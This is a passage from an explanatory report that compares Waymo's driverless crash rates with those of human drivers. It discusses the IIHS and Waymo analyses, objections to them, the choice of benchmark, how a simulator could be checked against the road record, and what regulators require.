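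They also extend the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million death-free miles, and the assessor had 90% confidence in it beforehand. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. Comparing the two versions in simulation could supply some of this confidence, provided the simulator's errors affect both alike.

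### The road record so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest public record of driverless miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares this record with that of human drivers. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers fund.

The researchers started with the crash reports that companies operating automated vehicles must file with the US government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, events on private property and cases where a person was driving, they had 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the vehicle's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes that involved Waymo cars without a human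 driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on comparable roads. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS news release about the study, gives the difference as 4%. Waymo had only two police-reportable crashes there, so its true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

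Waymo's newer data cover more than five times as many miles. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The two analyses give almost the same reduction for injury crashes, but the rates behind it are very different:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
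| Driverless miles | about 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Waymo counts nearly every crash with an alleged injury, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues might have judged too slight to report. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Such choices greatly affect the estimated rate for human drivers, which in San Francisco is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's data.

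### Objections to the comparison

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on a subjective judgement about which crashes a person would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any kind in the IIHS sample, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. If we count only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues confidently judged reportable, the rate falls to 0.5 per million miles.

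The conclusion is stronger than this range implies. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if a person would have reported 203 of the 372 crashes, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. Police involvement provides a rough independent check. The federal reports mention it in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the rest. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. That would put Waymo's rate at about 1.7 per million, still 59% below the human rate.

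Counting crashes in which an airbag deploys avoids the question of judgement, because a company has to report every one. Waymo reports 0.29 such crashes per million miles, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, a reduction of 82% with no adjustment for unreported human crashes. The injury comparison also shows an 82% reduction, but it includes that adjustment, and without it the reduction would be about 74%.

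Another objection is that about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues agree that this is one reason for the low injury rate. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Because the reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are about the same, empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

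Both analyses exclude freeways from the human and the Waymo figures, but the remaining roads still differ. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. They compared drivers in the same cities, and the mix of cities makes little difference. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

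### Which human driver?

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that it reflects how people actually drive, not how well they could, and that beating it doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by the researcher Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, compared with about 92 million for all drivers. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle matches unimpaired drivers would take about 600 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million for the average of all drivers.

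Waymo compares its software with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts. It doesn't publish a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and unimpaired. The average driver is the right benchmark for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but a regulator deciding how good a machine ought to be could reasonably set a higher standard.

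Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises this comparison because it was unclear how the researchers had identified crashes within the city, and because the human crash rate rested on generous assumptions. If those assumptions made the human rate too high, they would also make the automated vehicles look safer by comparison.

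The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each time one of its vehicles is in a crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. The human rate of 1.86 that Sun and colleagues used for Autoware looks like a count of crashes. If so, Autoware's simulated crash rate was about 1,300 times the human rate, not 2,200.

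The figure of 275 million miles has the same problem. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. With this benchmark, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo's record includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

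### Checking a simulator against the road

Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes have a standard error of about 8, or 12%, which makes the 95% margin about 25%. If a simulator had predicted 1.2 police-reportable crashes per million miles for these cars, the road record would support it. The record would be enough to reject a prediction of 0.5 or 2.5. Waymo's published rates allow a similar calculation for injuries:

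| Event | Approximate number | Miles | True rate, relative to the measured one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 64 | 50 million | 0.8 to 1.3 times |
| Injury crash | 182 | 271 million | 0.9 to 1.2 times |
| Serious or fatal injury crash | 3 | 271 million | 0.2 to 2.9 times |

A road record can check simulated rates fairly well for common crashes, but hardly at all for fatal ones. Suppose one simulator predicts a fatal crash every 500 million miles and another predicts one every 5 billion. The chance of no fatal crash in 271 million miles is 58% under the first prediction and 95% under the second, so a record with no fatal crashes would barely favour one over the other.

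Even for common crashes, matching the total is weak evidence that a simulator reproduces the vehicle's own mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5, and that other road users mainly caused the remaining 54. A simulator with realistic human drivers could therefore predict the total well while being badly wrong about Waymo's software. Comparing crash types is a harder test. For example, a good simulator should reproduce the imbalance in rear-end crashes between two vehicles, where other drivers hit a Waymo car 13 times and a Waymo car hit another vehicle twice.

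A fair check also needs a prediction made in advance for the same software, roads and definition of a crash. The definition matters because Waymo's driverless cars had almost six times as many crashes of any kind as police-reportable ones.

A short search found no published case comparing a simulated crash rate with the later road rate of the same system. Sun and colleagues give no road crash rate for Autoware. Liu and colleagues matched their simulation to Michigan crash records, but that checks the simulated human drivers, not the automated vehicle. Autoware's simulated rate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles could be checked with little driving, since it would produce 64 crashes in about 15,000 miles, but no one could responsibly allow those crashes. Checking the rate of a vehicle safe enough to drive unsupervised would take tens of millions of miles.

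### The closest published comparison

Waymo has combined real and simulated crashes in a single record. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. Operators sometimes took control to prevent a crash, so the real crashes alone would have made the software look too safe. For each takeover, the researchers simulated what would have happened without it:

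1. They ran the same version of the software from the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that path with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again for contact.

This method needs no assumptions about how often dangerous situations arise, because each simulation starts from a real one and covers only a few seconds. The result still depends on the model of human reactions, which gives a single response in each situation although real people vary. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. The researchers counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Eight were severe enough to deploy an airbag, and five of these were simulated.

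We can compare these figures only loosely with Waymo's later driverless record. The 2019 data imply about 1.3 airbag-level crashes per million miles, over four times the 0.30 that Waymo now reports for Phoenix. The 2019 rate is based on only eight crashes, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 0.56, is above the Phoenix rate. For contacts of any kind, however, the 2019 data imply a lower rate of 7.6 per million miles, whereas Waymo reported 20 contacts in its first million driverless miles, nine of them without damage.

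Better software or an overly pessimistic simulation could explain the fall in severe crashes. The increase in minor contacts may have come from different driving, since 8 of the 20 contacts were related to parking. Telling these explanations apart would require simulated and real results for the same software, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the simulation.

### What regulators ask for

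*UN Regulation 157* covers automated lane keeping, and *EU Regulation 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and also take human performance as the baseline for acceptable risk. The EU regulation ties its criteria to the conditions in which the system will operate, but the UN regulation does not. To compare a simulated failure probability with such a baseline, a developer therefore has to convert it into a crash rate for the intended roads, which adds uncertainty about how often each scenario occurs.

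The US federal order requires crash reports but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable or possibly reportable, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish enough mileage data. In June 2025, the government raised the damage threshold for reports, which makes the reported crashes more like those people report to the police. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government also require mileage by month, location and whether a person was supervising, and that crash reports state who or what was driving just before impact. For checking simulators, mileage by software version would be at least as useful. A developer could then file a predicted crash rate before each release, and outsiders could compare it with the rate that followed.
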